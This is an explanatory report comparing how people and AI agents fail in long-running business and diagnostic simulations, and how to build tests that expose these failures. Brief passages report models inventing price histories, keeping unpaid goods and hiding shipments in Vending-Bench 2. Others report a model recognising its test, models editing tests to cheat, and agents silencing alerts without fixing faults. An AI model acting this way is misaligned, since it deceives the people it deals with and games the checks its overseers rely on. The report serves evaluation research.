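The human comparisons rest on very few people. Three people with no experience of online selling played MerchantBench and finished with an average of about 218,000 yuan. The best agent, Qwen3.7-Max in a harness called Hermes, averaged 59,000 yuan, with a standard deviation equal to 55% of that average. Several of the MerchantBench researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In FM-Bench, the people did worse than the models. The game ended early for four of six beginners after they were fired repeatedly, while every model reached year 20.

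### Managers that gradually stop managing

Some agents in MerchantBench gradually stopped running their shops. Shi and colleagues call one form of this "control-loop narrowing", in which the agent looks for fewer new products, changes fewer prices and investigates fewer problems, until it does little except react to news from suppliers. Qwen3.7-Max, in a simple harness called ReAct, at first acted in 68% of its twice-daily decision periods, but later in 23%. Meanwhile, checks on suppliers grew from 14% to 34% of its tool calls.

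This resembles the repair-service behaviour of some Lohhausen players, who fixed whatever was most obviously broken. A shop with no supplier problems can still be failing because it sells fans in winter. The agent didn't have to wait, since it had tens of thousands of other products to choose from.

On day 104, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its shop could not recover. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods, although it could still have changed products or prices. This kind of premature closure is hard to escape because an agent that believes nothing will help stops trying the actions that could prove it wrong.

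Some agents also became passive in CEO-Bench. Claude Opus 4.7's notes show it repeatedly deciding to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Opus 4.8 tried many things early on but became passive once it had some money in reserve. But Fable 5 was still revising its plans near the end.

But constant activity does not guarantee success. A rule-based program in MerchantBench acted in every period and still finished behind 10 of the 16 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol was active almost all the time in ReAct and noticeably less often in Hermes, yet it made more money in Hermes.

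### Slow responses to late results

In MerchantBench, a product can sell well for some time before refunds begin. In runs that Shi and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad results to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product on sale to observe it for longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed nothing after refunds. The human players removed risky products and searched for similar ones, which kept the demand without the risk. Waiting is reasonable after a single refund, because good products get refunds too, but most kinds of failed order also bring a fine and lower the shop's rating.

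The rating affects sales of everything in the shop, so agents had a reason to raise it directly. After an early bad review cut its shop's rating to three stars, Qwen3.7-Max changed the prices of 40 products to bring in more trouble-free orders. Such orders raise the rating, but if the agent keeps selling the product that earned the bad review, it is treating a symptom, and another bad review may lower the rating again.

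In YC-Bench, an agent may miss a deadline because the client is a trap, because it assigned the wrong staff, or because the staff had too many jobs. The agent can't identify the cause from one failure, but it can from a record of results for each client if well-staffed jobs keep failing for one client and succeed for others. For half of the models, trap clients made up a larger share of accepted jobs than their 32% share of the market, so these models had learned nothing useful about trap clients or had even come to prefer them. Failing to spot these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

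In FM-Bench, AI agents managing football clubs helped drive up the prices they had to meet. When a club rejects a bid for a player, it secretly raises the lowest price it will accept, so an agent that starts low and creeps upward keeps pushing that price up. This is somewhat like the beer game, where players create the swings they try to correct. The median model made 30 offers for every player it signed, while Fable 5 needed 9 and a program that could see the hidden prices needed 1. That program is an unfair standard, but Wang and colleagues found that no model learned what price a club would accept, even after hundreds of rejections.

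Agents handled delays better when they could see the date. A player's contract shows when it ends, and Fable 5 typically began to renew one 18 months before it expired, while Opus 4.8 began 10 months before. A rejected bid, by contrast, doesn't show how far the price has moved.

A short test can miss all this. On one random seed in FM-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score after 5 and 10 years but finished twelfth of 15. The ranking after 5 years correlated only weakly with the final ranking (0.19).

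### Wrong beliefs that survive in the notes

A simulated year of business produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the harness deletes or summarises older material and the agent relies on its own notes. Agents tend to record their conclusions without the observations behind them, so an agent can keep a wrong belief after it has lost access to the evidence against it.

The clearest case is a MerchantBench run in which Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and kept this theory in memory. Its shop went from 47 products on day 54 to 3 on day 322. The theory was false because the simulation calculates a product's orders from that product's own demand, price and time on sale, together with the hour and the shop's rating. The number of other products does not affect orders, so each removal only lost sales.

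Opus could have tested the theory that the shop had too many products by removing ten and checking whether the others sold more. However, the simulation gives older listings less exposure, so their sales may fall regardless of how many products the shop has. An agent that blamed this decline on the shop still having too many products would have become more confident in its mistake. It is unclear from the published account whether Opus reasoned this way.

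Qwen3.7-Max made a simpler memory error. On day 282, it wrongly treated day 285 as the end of the game and stopped filling empty places in its shop, although 83 days remained. It corrected the error only after day 285 had passed and the game continued.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well agents keep notes. In FM-Bench, every decision begins with a fresh conversation, and the agent has only its notebook, a status report and a searchable archive of past events. The researchers compared the notebook's wording from one season to the next on a scale from 0 (a complete rewrite) to 1 (no change). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91 because it kept adding text, which made current facts hard to find among old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 and rewrote so much that it lost its plans before it could carry them out. Fable 5, the best manager, scored 0.39, but Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst, scored 0.31,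 which was the median. The scale measures how much an agent rewrites, and an agent can rewrite its notes heavily while keeping a false belief.

In YC-Bench, the agent sees only its 20 most recent turns and whatever it has written down, and use of the notes was the best predictor of success. In about two thirds of the runs, the agent kept no list of clients to avoid, so it could easily accept another job from a trap client that had already harmed it.

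An agent can also write down the right plan and not follow it. In a version of FM-Bench where all the models competed, Opus 4.8 noted in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19 it noted that the scoring formula discounts large reserves and that it should spend them on young players. It still finished twelfth out of 16, with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

### What a bank balance leaves out

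The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard ranks models only by their average final balance. EnterpriseArena gives zero to a company that runs out of cash and otherwise scores its final value, adjusted for remaining cash and the cost of using tools. CEO-Bench, MerchantBench, YC-Bench and FM-Bench also rank agents mainly by a final figure, but their papers include measures or descriptions of what the agents did during the runs. Without these, the narrowing loops and false beliefs would have appeared only as lower profits.

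A company can finish with a high balance even when it is barely operating. In its best CEO-Bench run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, while Fable 5 still had some in the last week. Their final balances differed by about a tenth, but only Fable's company had customers left to serve after day 500. Because only cash on day 500 counted, Sol may have been right to wind its company down, but the balance doesn't show whether it planned the closure or the company collapsed too late to hurt the result.

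An agent can also reach a high balance without understanding the firm. The rule-based program in CEO-Bench earned more than any agent, yet it formed no explanation of why customers stay or leave. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests 18 models on running an online shop for a year and scores six abilities separately from money. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about 14 times its starting funds, but ranked sixteenth at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but in the middle on earnings.

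Some profits come from dishonest methods. In the September 2026 runs of Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Chen and colleagues add that the suppliers in this simulation are played by a language model, which may reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

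A low balance is just as ambiguous, because a model can have detailed information about how the simulation works and still earn less than others. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected that it was in a test and recalled from the published paper how the program calculates sales. But it interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

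The same difficulty arises with real money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets agents start their own online businesses. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent little. Three days is also too short to judge a new business.

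CEO-Bench requires the agent to predict each week how much cash it will have in four weeks. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt in every run. These predictions are a stricter test of understanding than profit because luck helps less, though an agent that does nothing can predict its cash quite well.

### When the other firms are agents too

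The agents described so far dealt mostly with programs that follow fixed rules. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run coffee farms, roasters and shops in a simulated economy and trade with one another for 90 days. Eight models each took a turn running one roaster, while the same background model ran the other five firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind.

Sonnet 5.5 did worst in Joo and colleagues' simulated supply chain, where it largely ignored goods in transit. This does not contradict its income in CoffeeBench, because the rival models were different and a roaster can also profit by negotiating well. But a company that chose Sonnet for that income might not discover its weakness with delays until an event such as a port closure held up the company's goods.

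In the competitive version of FM-Bench, 15 models and one simple program ran rival clubs in the same league for 20 years. The most successful clubs had won the title year after year against scripted opponents, but in this version ten different models won it at least once, and the champion kept the title in only 2 of 19 seasons, because rivals bid for the same players. Gemini 3 Flash led the league in year 5 after heavy trading, but was fired twice late in the game and came thirteenth overall. Fable 5 again had the highest score, though it won only four titles. This was a single run, so another run could produce a different order.

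### From firms to towns and pastures

These benchmarks concern businesses and football clubs, and none is a version of Lohhausen, Tanaland or Moro. Success in them is weak evidence that an agent could govern a town or manage grazing land. An agent in CEO-Bench knows from the first day that success is measured in cash, whereas players in Lohhausen had only a vague goal. The agent also starts with a well-organised database, while players in Moro had to think of the right questions to ask.

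The two kinds of simulation also differ in how long mistakes last. A declining football club in FM-Bench can recover, and a fired manager gets up to three new starts, though this lowers the score. Opus 4.8 could have restocked its empty shop on any day of the year. Overgrazed pasture in Moro never recovers, so an agent that learns from its mistakes quickly enough to rescue a shop might still learn too late to prevent permanent damage there.

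## Do people and AI agents fail for the same reasons?

Claude Opus 4.8 emptied its online shop because of a theory it never tested, much as teams at the chocolate company raised a price or changed a recipe on untested theories. The causes may differ, however, because the main psychological explanation of such errors depends on feelings that a language model may not have. The likely causes in agents are their training, memory and reasoning ability, and researchers have tested only some of these.

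### The wish to feel competent

Jens Rasmussen and James Reason, two influential researchers on human error, explained mistakes in unfamiliar situations mainly by people's limited knowledge and mental capacity. On this view, managers fail because they can attend to only a few things at once and forget others. Dörner and Güss agree that attention and memory fail, but think errors usually start with emotion. They argue that people make most of the 24 errors to protect their feeling of competence, the sense that they can cope with the task.

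Their account, PSI theory, pictures three human needs as tanks. One holds affiliation (acceptance by other people), one certainty (being able to predict what will happen) and one competence. Success fills the competence tank, while failures, surprises and disapproval drain it. As the level falls:

1. The person becomes tense and concentrates on whatever might restore the feeling.
2. Thinking becomes faster and coarser. The person recalls only the strongest associations, plans superficially and overlooks side effects.
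3. The person does something that brings quick relief, whether or not it helps with the problem.

The theory predicts all three failures. People close prematurely because accepting an explanation brings immediate relief, which further checking could take away. They chase symptoms because acting on a symptom produces a visible result. The chocolate team that cut production after a bad month could be sure of making fewer bars, whereas an advertising campaign might have failed. People ignore evidence against a plan or explain it away because it is a sign of failure. Dörner and Güss suspect that the team that kept advertising its chocolate as modern was also tired of arguing and wanted to keep the peace.

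Dörner and Güss link 16 of the 24 errors to a need for competence and 7 to a need for certainty, with some overlap. They inferred these motives from watching people play, without measuring anyone's feelings or heart rate, and present the theory as something for future studies to test. They also use the same motive to explain opposite errors. One group wanted to drop milk chocolate after a slight dip in sales and others avoided making any decision, both supposedly to feel competent. The theory will be hard to disprove until it can predict which error a threatened person will make.

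### Does an agent have anything to protect?

If agents held on to failing plans to protect their standing, as people do, a threat to that standing should make them hold on harder. Barkett and colleagues came close to testing this when they had o4-mini play an executive. They told the model that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. It still gave slightly less money to a failing division it had chosen than to one a predecessor had chosen. In 500 trials where it played an adviser instead, it never endorsed a plan to reinvest in a failing division. This is evidence against that motive in one model from 2025, though the model had no real job to lose.

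*Breaking Bad* (2026) found something closer to a sense of failing in language models, including Qwen3.6-27B. A pattern of activity inside the models tracks how badly a task is going. Making this pattern slightly stronger or weaker while a model worked on impossible tasks changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes and how often it cheated by editing the test. When the researchers weakened the pattern too much, the model could hardly interpret failure at all. The pattern therefore affects persistence, as the feeling of competence does in PSI theory, but the experiment does not show that a model avoids bad news to feel better.

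### Habits learned from human text

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, much of it written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them on examples of instructions and good responses. Models might pick up human errors at either stage.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tested every combination for 32 biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

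The experiment shows when models acquire their biases, but not that they copy them from people. In their original fine-tuned versions, T5 shared the human preference for guaranteed outcomes, while OLMo tended toward the opposite preference, although both had learned from human text. The models were also small and old, and they only answered single questions. The idea that human text teaches an agent to stop an investigation early is still a conjecture.

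### Training that rewards results

Developers also train agents by letting them attempt tasks many times and reinforcing whatever they did in the successful attempts. An agent that restores a website is rewarded whether or not it understood the fault, so this training might teach symptom-chasing. None of the experiments described here tests that idea, but one tests whether such training makes agents persist with a familiar method.

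Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built small language models that knew nothing except 9 million simple games. In one game, a key normally opens a chest but fails one time in five. Some chests have a changed lock, on which the key never works and the player needs a hammer. A single failure looks the same in both cases. If a share v of the locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures is:

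v ÷ (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

Switching to the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%. If 5% of locks have changed, the best strategy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch.

| Failures of the key | Probability of a changed lock | Model chooses hammer, before reward training | Model chooses hammer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

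After reward training, the models switched less often when the odds were against switching and more often when the odds favored it, so the training did not simply make them less likely to switch.

But when timely switches made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs taught a model to switch. Training also removed between a quarter and a half of the models' small initial tendency to switch. A model that almost never tries the hammer almost never gets a reward for it, while the key keeps earning rewards. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch at the 1-in-232 level. The experiment shows one way training can cause persistence, but these models were tiny, and the same thing may or may not happen in commercial agents.

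Training can also weaken a useful habit that it doesn't reward. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained a conversational agent that could look up information while the user was still speaking. The first version of the reward gave credit for correct answers but little or none for early look-ups. Correctness rose, but on one type of question the share of cases with an early look-up fell from 100% to 21%. An agent rewarded only for repairs might similarly stop running tests that would confirm a diagnosis, but this too is a conjecture.

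### Lost memory and missing predictions

An agent may drop a correct belief because its harness has discarded the evidence for it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* includes two sets of games that GPT-6 Astra played with different harnesses. One harness kept only the model's notes, while the other kept more of its earlier reasoning. With notes alone, the model later abandoned 55 of the 221 game rules it had correctly recognised (25%), compared with 4 of 132 (3%) with the fuller record. The difference is consistent with lost memory causing errors, but the harnesses also differed in how much of the model's thinking was publicly visible, and so in how easily the researchers could tell when it had abandoned a rule.

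Lost memory cannot explain every wrong diagnosis. In the LUCA study, models had the complete record of an investigation and still did much worse when they had to work out what each possible cause predicted. Gogleva and colleagues changed only whether the models received those predictions, so difficulty working them out is the best-supported of the candidate explanations for failure, though the evidence comes from a single artificial task. They did not test people, so the weakness may not be unique to AI.

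### The same games for people and agents

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, people and agents each corrected about three quarters of their wrong conclusions. The human figure comes from only 15 cases, so the true rate could easily be from about 50% to 90%. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* has much more data on failed plans. People recovered from 916 of 1,002 (91%) and agents from 728 of 822 (89%).

Both sets of rates come only from players who finished their games. The human players had to pass a practice game first, and giving up on a later game ended their session. An invented example shows how much this can hide:

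- In each of two groups, 100 players form one wrong belief each. In one group 90 players correct it, and in the other only 50 do.
- Everyone who corrects the belief finishes the game, but only one in ten of the others does.
- Among those who finish, the correction rates are 90 of 91 (99%) and 50 of 55 (91%).

A real difference of 40 percentage points has shrunk to 8, so the similar rates in the study cannot show that people and agents are equally good at changing their minds. To establish that, researchers would also need the games that people abandoned and those that agents lost.

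In the records, people and agents seem to explore differently. When people acted to gain information, they had no particular hypothesis 41% of the time, compared with 11% for agents. People also said 79 times that they did not understand a rule and had no explanation for it, while agents said so 29 times. An agent that always has an explanation ready may be more likely to accept a wrong one. But agents write their ideas as definite statements, so some of the difference may come from how each group expresses itself.

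### Gambling and changing rules

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 360 people, mostly young students, with five models on three standard psychological tests. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models scored higher than people on each test.

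The rule-change test is the most relevant to persistence. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which one counts, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. A perseverative error means using the old rule after it has changed. People made fewer perseverative errors than other errors, while four of the five models made more.

This does not show that the models were more likely than people to stick with an old rule, since those four also got more matches right than people did. Even a perfect player will make one perseverative error after each unannounced change, by using the old rule. The player then has an even chance of picking the right one of the two remaining rules, and so makes about two perseverative errors for each error of another kind. Models that make few careless mistakes will show a similar pattern.

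In a betting test, people staked more as their chances improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% of their points whatever the odds. In a person, betting this way can be a sign of addiction or depression. In this test it also earned the highest scores, because staking the maximum every time gives the best expected result. The models' betting may therefore reflect a sound calculation, even though the same behaviour could be a symptom in a person.

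In every round, the prompt also listed the model's earlier choices and their results, while people had to remember theirs. Some of the models' advantage may come from this record. The test cannot show how a model would behave if its harness had deleted part of the history.

### Models as stand-ins for people

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine published experiments on business decisions with 11 older models, none of which used extended reasoning. The models often reproduced the direction of the effect found in people, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so in seven of the nine experiments. But the models' answers clustered around a few values and varied much less than people's.

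One of the experiments, on forecasting, shows how little a matching effect can mean. Each day, players predicted the next day's demand. The researchers estimated how strongly they reacted to their latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

The ideal α is 0 in a stable market, where errors are noise, and 0.94 in an unstable one, where most changes last. Like people, all 11 models reacted too much in stable markets and too little in unstable ones.

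| Market | Best α | People | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

If demand in the unstable market jumps from 100 to 200, the best new forecast is 194. People would predict 189, but GPT-4 would predict only 133. Both react too little, but people are nearly right, while GPT-4 mostly keeps its old forecast. In the stable market, people, not GPT-4, went badly wrong because they overreacted to noise.

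A model's failure to match people can be just as misleading. In the beer game, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the human finding that sharing stock information steadies orders. But Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, while the human replications used 0.05, so a model could show the human effect and still count as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason in steps and had another model rate its explanations. The explanations sometimes gave uncertainty as a reason to repeat the same action round after round, a habit that people mostly lacked. In many experiments, the model's decisions were least like people's when this happened. People kept adjusting after bad results, sometimes too much. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can match a human result for the wrong reason, and they recommend checking how each simulated player reached its decisions.

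### What this means for testing

A remedy has to fit the cause. Dörner and Güss advise people to stop and ask why they are about to act, so they notice when they are acting out of anger or to show their power. This may help a manager who is afraid of looking incompetent, but it won't restore evidence that a harness has deleted or help an agent work out what a rival explanation predicts. Telling search agents to look for evidence against their leading explanation helped some models and hurt another, which suggests that they were not all failing for the same reason.

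A tester can look for the cause by changing one thing in the scenario at a time and running each version several times. If an agent holds to a false belief when it has only its notes but drops it when given the full record, the notes probably caused the error. If it keeps the belief even with the full record but drops it when told what each explanation predicts, it probably cannot work out the predictions by itself. Changing the agent's role from responsible manager to newcomer would test for something like the human wish to save face.

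Tests made for people can also miss problems that people rarely have. The designers of Moro and Lohhausen had little reason to check whether players knew what day it was, but Qwen3.7-Max stopped restocking its shop in MerchantBench because it had the wrong end date. The profits of the three people who ran the same shop are a useful benchmark, but comparing profits would not have revealed that mistake.

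## How can a simulation be built to reveal these failures in an AI agent?

A simulation can reveal a failure only if the agent has a chance to fail and the failure causes harm before the run ends. LUCA's sessions end before a fault left in place could cause more trouble. The simulated companies run for long enough, but so much happens in them that it is hard to tell which decision was the mistake. A small simulation built around a single fault can avoid both problems.

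### What the simulation needs

1. **A misleading first clue.** If the first explanation that comes to mind is always right, an agent that stops there loses nothing. The simulation should therefore suggest a plausible but wrong cause early on, and offer an affordable test that can rule it out.
2. **A quick remedy for the symptom.** It has to work, or the agent would have no reason to repeat it.
3. **A slow remedy for the cause.** It should cost more at first and bring no benefit for a while. Otherwise an agent could find it just by watching which action improves the figures.
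4. **Evidence against the obvious explanation.** An agent that has settled on the wrong cause must later see results that clearly contradict it. Without them, keeping the explanation is not an error.
5. **Time for a relapse.** The symptom should return whenever the agent stops treating it, and the run should last until repeated treatment has cost more than a repair.

The designer also has to check by simulation, as Gogleva and colleagues did for LUCA, that the agent can find the true cause with the tests available. Otherwise, the designer may blame an agent for failing to solve an insoluble problem. In organisms where some experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, about 12 of the 63 available experiments did so on average. Experiments could rule out every rival in 39 of the organisms that had rivals. One experiment was enough in 24 of these, and the other 15 required several.

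### A factory with too many complaints

In an invented example, a worn machine in a factory causes 20 customer complaints a month, and each complaint costs the company 1. An agent runs the company for 12 months and tries to keep the total cost low. It has two remedies:

- Compensation costs 4 a month and halves that month's complaints.
- A repair ordered at the start of month 1 costs 30 and removes the fault from month 4. Complaints then fall to 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, because customers still have some of the faulty goods.

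A month with the fault therefore costs 20 without compensation and 14 with it (10 for complaints and 4 for compensation). The table shows the total cost so far under four policies.

| After month | Do nothing | Compensation alone | Repair alone | Repair, plus compensation in months 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 42 | 90 | 72 |
| 6 | 120 | 84 | 107.5 | 89.5 |
| 7 | 140 | 98 | 108.8 | 90.8 |
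| 8 | 160 | 112 | 109.4 | 91.4 |
| 12 | 240 | 168 | 110.0 | 92.0 |

After six months, compensation alone is the cheapest policy. The combined policy becomes cheaper than compensation alone in month 7, and repair alone in month 8. A test that ended after six months would therefore reward symptom-chasing, because an agent that never repaired the machine would get the best score.

The cheapest policy over the year includes compensation, because customers need relief while the company waits for the repair. Relieving the symptom is a mistake only when it replaces the repair. A test that penalised every compensation payment would push agents towards the policy without compensation, which costs 110 instead of 92.

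The agent has to know how long the game will last. If the factory is going to close after six months, the agent is right to pay compensation and leave the machine alone. A designer who changes the prices can estimate when the combined policy starts to pay:

break-even time ≈ repair delay + (repair cost + one month's usual complaint cost) ÷ monthly cost with compensation

The formula includes the usual complaint cost because the complaints that follow a repair (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) add up to about 20. Here it gives 3 + (30 + 20) ÷ 14, or about 6.6 months. If the repair cost 110 instead of 30, the result would be 12.3 months, and compensation alone would be the best policy for the whole year.

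### A false clue and a way to check it

So far the agent knows that the machine is at fault. To test its diagnosis, the designer hides the fault and adds a coincidence by having the factory change its raw material supplier in the month the complaints began. The monthly report mentions the new supplier on its first page. The maintenance log, which the agent has to request, shows that the machine missed a service at about the same time.

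Returning to the old supplier also costs 30 and takes effect from month 4, but it doesn't fix a worn machine. Before choosing, the agent can pay 2 for a discriminating test, a trial batch made with the old material, and learn at the start of the next month how many items are defective. The batch should have almost no defects if the new material is to blame, while defects should be as common as before if the machine is.

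The batch must be large enough to distinguish between the two causes. Suppose the worn machine spoils one item in 20. A batch of 20 items then has a 36% chance of containing no defects (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times), which would wrongly suggest that the supplier is at fault. With 100 items, the chance is only 0.6%. The designer could also offer the small batch at a lower price, to test whether an agent recognises a weak result. The models in LUCA often settled on one cause when a result was consistent with both.

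### How three agents would play

Agent A chases symptoms by paying compensation every month and never looking for a cause. Complaints hold steady at 10, so the problem appears to be under control in the monthly report. Agent A's policy costs 168 over the year, and the machine is still worn at the end.

Agent B reads about the new supplier in month 1 and immediately pays to return to the old one without ordering a trial batch, which is premature closure. It pays compensation for three months while it waits. In month 4 the old material arrives, the agent stops the compensation, and complaints return to 20. The agent decides that customers must still be using goods made with the bad material, resumes compensation in month 5 and never reconsiders.

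That excuse can be tested. If the material had been the cause, complaints would have halved each month from month 4, and with compensation there would be only about one in month 6, but Agent B sees ten. By then it is persisting despite the evidence, and the compensation, which lessens the effects of its mistake, has become symptom-chasing.

Agent C pays compensation in month 1 and orders a trial batch. At the start of month 2 it learns that defects are just as common with the old material, so it checks the maintenance log and orders the repair. It keeps paying compensation until the end of month 4, and complaints start to fall in month 5.

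| Agent | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months | Fault removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: compensates only | 84 | 168 | No |
| B: blames the supplier and does not reconsider | 120 | 204 | No |
| C: tests, then repairs | 103 | 108 | Yes |

Suppose agent B had corrected its mistake by ordering the repair at the start of month 5. Its total after 12 months would be 183, still more than agent A's, and would not fall below agent A's until month 14. After 18 months, the totals would be 184 for agent B with the correction, 252 for agent A, and 288 for agent B without the correction. A test meant to reward agents for correcting a mistake therefore has to run longer than one that only rewards the right first choice.

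### Random variants

In this one version of the game, an agent that guessed correctly, ordered the repair in month 1 and paid compensation for three months would spend 92. Agent C, which investigates carefully, spends 16 more because of the trial batch and the month's delay.

The designer can correct this by adding a version in which the supplier really is to blame. The reports look the same in both versions until the agent runs a test. An agent that always repairs the machine first wastes 30 in half of its games. If it notices the failure after month 4 and changes supplier, it spends 183 in those games, for an average of 138 across the two versions. Agent C spends about 108 in either version. The second version also stops agents from succeeding by rejecting whatever explanation looks obvious.

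Other details should vary too, such as prices, delays and the size of the trial batch. A program can generate them from a seed, so that every agent faces the same set of games and the designer can recreate any of them. For example, each LUCA organism can be rebuilt exactly from its seed, difficulty level and number of genes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the seeds for all random events, and publishing the environment's version with every score so that nobody mistakenly compares results from different games.

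Random prices can also change which policy is best, as the repair costing 110 did. The designer should calculate the best policy for each variant, and could keep a few in which leaving the machine alone is correct. Otherwise an agent that always pays for repairs would appear to have better judgment than it does.

### Simple scripted players

Before testing an AI agent, the designer should run some simple programs through the game. One could do nothing, one could always pay compensation, two could each choose the same expensive remedy every time, and one could run the trial batch and follow its result. If a program that never investigates does as well across the variants as the one that runs the trial, the game does not test diagnosis.

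A program that does nothing can also expose mistakes in the scoring. An early version of LUCA's scorer counted all the healthy traits after a repair, including those that had never been abnormal. An agent could therefore score two thirds for a repair that changed nothing if one of the organism's three traits was abnormal. Gogleva and colleagues corrected the scorer after a reviewer noticed the problem, and added a control that makes no repair.

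Scripted players also help designers interpret difficulty levels. On LUCA's hard organisms, CausalSweep, the program that knows the formula but not the weights, scored 55% for diagnosis, while the best of the seven language models scored 40%. On the easy organisms, CausalSweep scored zero and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70%. The hard organisms gave enough information for a simple program to diagnose more than half of them, which a designer who looked only at the language models' scores might miss.

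### Invented names

An agent that recognises a simulation may recall how it works instead of investigating, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with the sales formula in Vending-Bench 2. Inventing names for the products, suppliers and machines makes this less likely, but an agent can still recognise a simulation from a famous structure or set of numbers, such as the jump in demand in the beer game.

Gogleva and colleagues tested whether names mattered in LUCA by replacing the invented gene names with real human ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 predicted the results of new experiments about equally well with either set of names. The researchers also reversed every activating and inhibiting effect, so that expectations from real biology would mislead the models. Six of the seven models did about as well as before, and GPT-4o did better. Neither test covered diagnosis. LUCA also assigns names to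 genes at random, so knowing what a real gene does could not have helped.

General knowledge, such as the fact that worn machines make bad parts, could help an agent a great deal in the factory. Using such knowledge is a legitimate skill, and a game with only meaningless names would not measure it. The designer could run the same game once as a factory and once with neutral labels to see how much of an agent's success depends on familiarity. Familiarity can also hurt, as in Beckmann's experiment, where people learned less with a familiar cherry tree than with an abstract machine.

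### A diagnosis before the repair

The agent should have to name the cause before it tries a repair, as in LUCA. Otherwise, it could name the target of whichever repair worked, which could be the wrong cause. In one LUCA session, Opus 4.6 concluded after 21 experiments that gene G012 was stuck at high activity. It blocked G012 and brought every trait back to its healthy range, but the actual fault was gene G018, stuck at low activity. Seeing the repair succeed would have strengthened the agent's belief in the wrong gene.

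LUCA's single, final diagnosis works for a test of premature closure, but it prevents the agent from showing that it can learn from a failed remedy. The factory simulation could instead require the agent to write down its explanation before each expensive remedy. The program would keep every version with its date, so a later correction could not erase the first answer.

Agent A should be able to compensate customers without giving a diagnosis, because they need relief whether or not anyone knows the cause. It could then finish the game without ever explaining the problem, so the program should ask for an explanation at the end. Asking every month would provide more information, but it might also prompt the agent to look for a cause it would otherwise have ignored. The designer could measure this effect by running some games with monthly questions and some without.

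### An alarm the agent cannot silence

An agent may remove the warning without fixing the problem. ITBench, an earlier benchmark for agents that maintain online services, has 18 repair problems. Clark and colleagues report that a program could pass 8 of them by repeatedly restarting the software, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. In ITBench and another benchmark, AIOpsLab, agents could also find and switch off the programs causing the faults. SREGym hides those programs and does not rely on alerts to judge a repair. For faults that can come back, its checking program also keeps monitoring the system after it appears to recover.

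In the factory, an agent with access to the complaints database might delete entries or close the complaint form. The simulation should therefore charge the company for every dissatisfied customer, whether or not a complaint reaches the database. Compensation would still reduce this cost, because it satisfies some customers.

The agent must also be unable to change the simulation itself. *DynaSchedBench* (2026), a benchmark for scheduling work, gives agents read-only snapshots, so their decisions cannot corrupt the clock or the stored state. But an agent with a command line might still find the simulation's files and read which machine is faulty, so the simulation should run on a separate computer that the agent can reach only through its permitted tools.

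### Converting an existing model

A designer can start from existing models instead of writing every simulation from scratch. System dynamics researchers model companies, fisheries and other systems using stocks, flows and feedback, and many of their models already contain realistic delays. Many of these models are in XMILE, a standard file format that different programs can read.

*SDGym* (Klu, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library that turns such a file into an environment for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program cannot change the equations, and the designer specifies which variables it can see, which constants it can change and within what limits, how often it acts, and what earns a reward.

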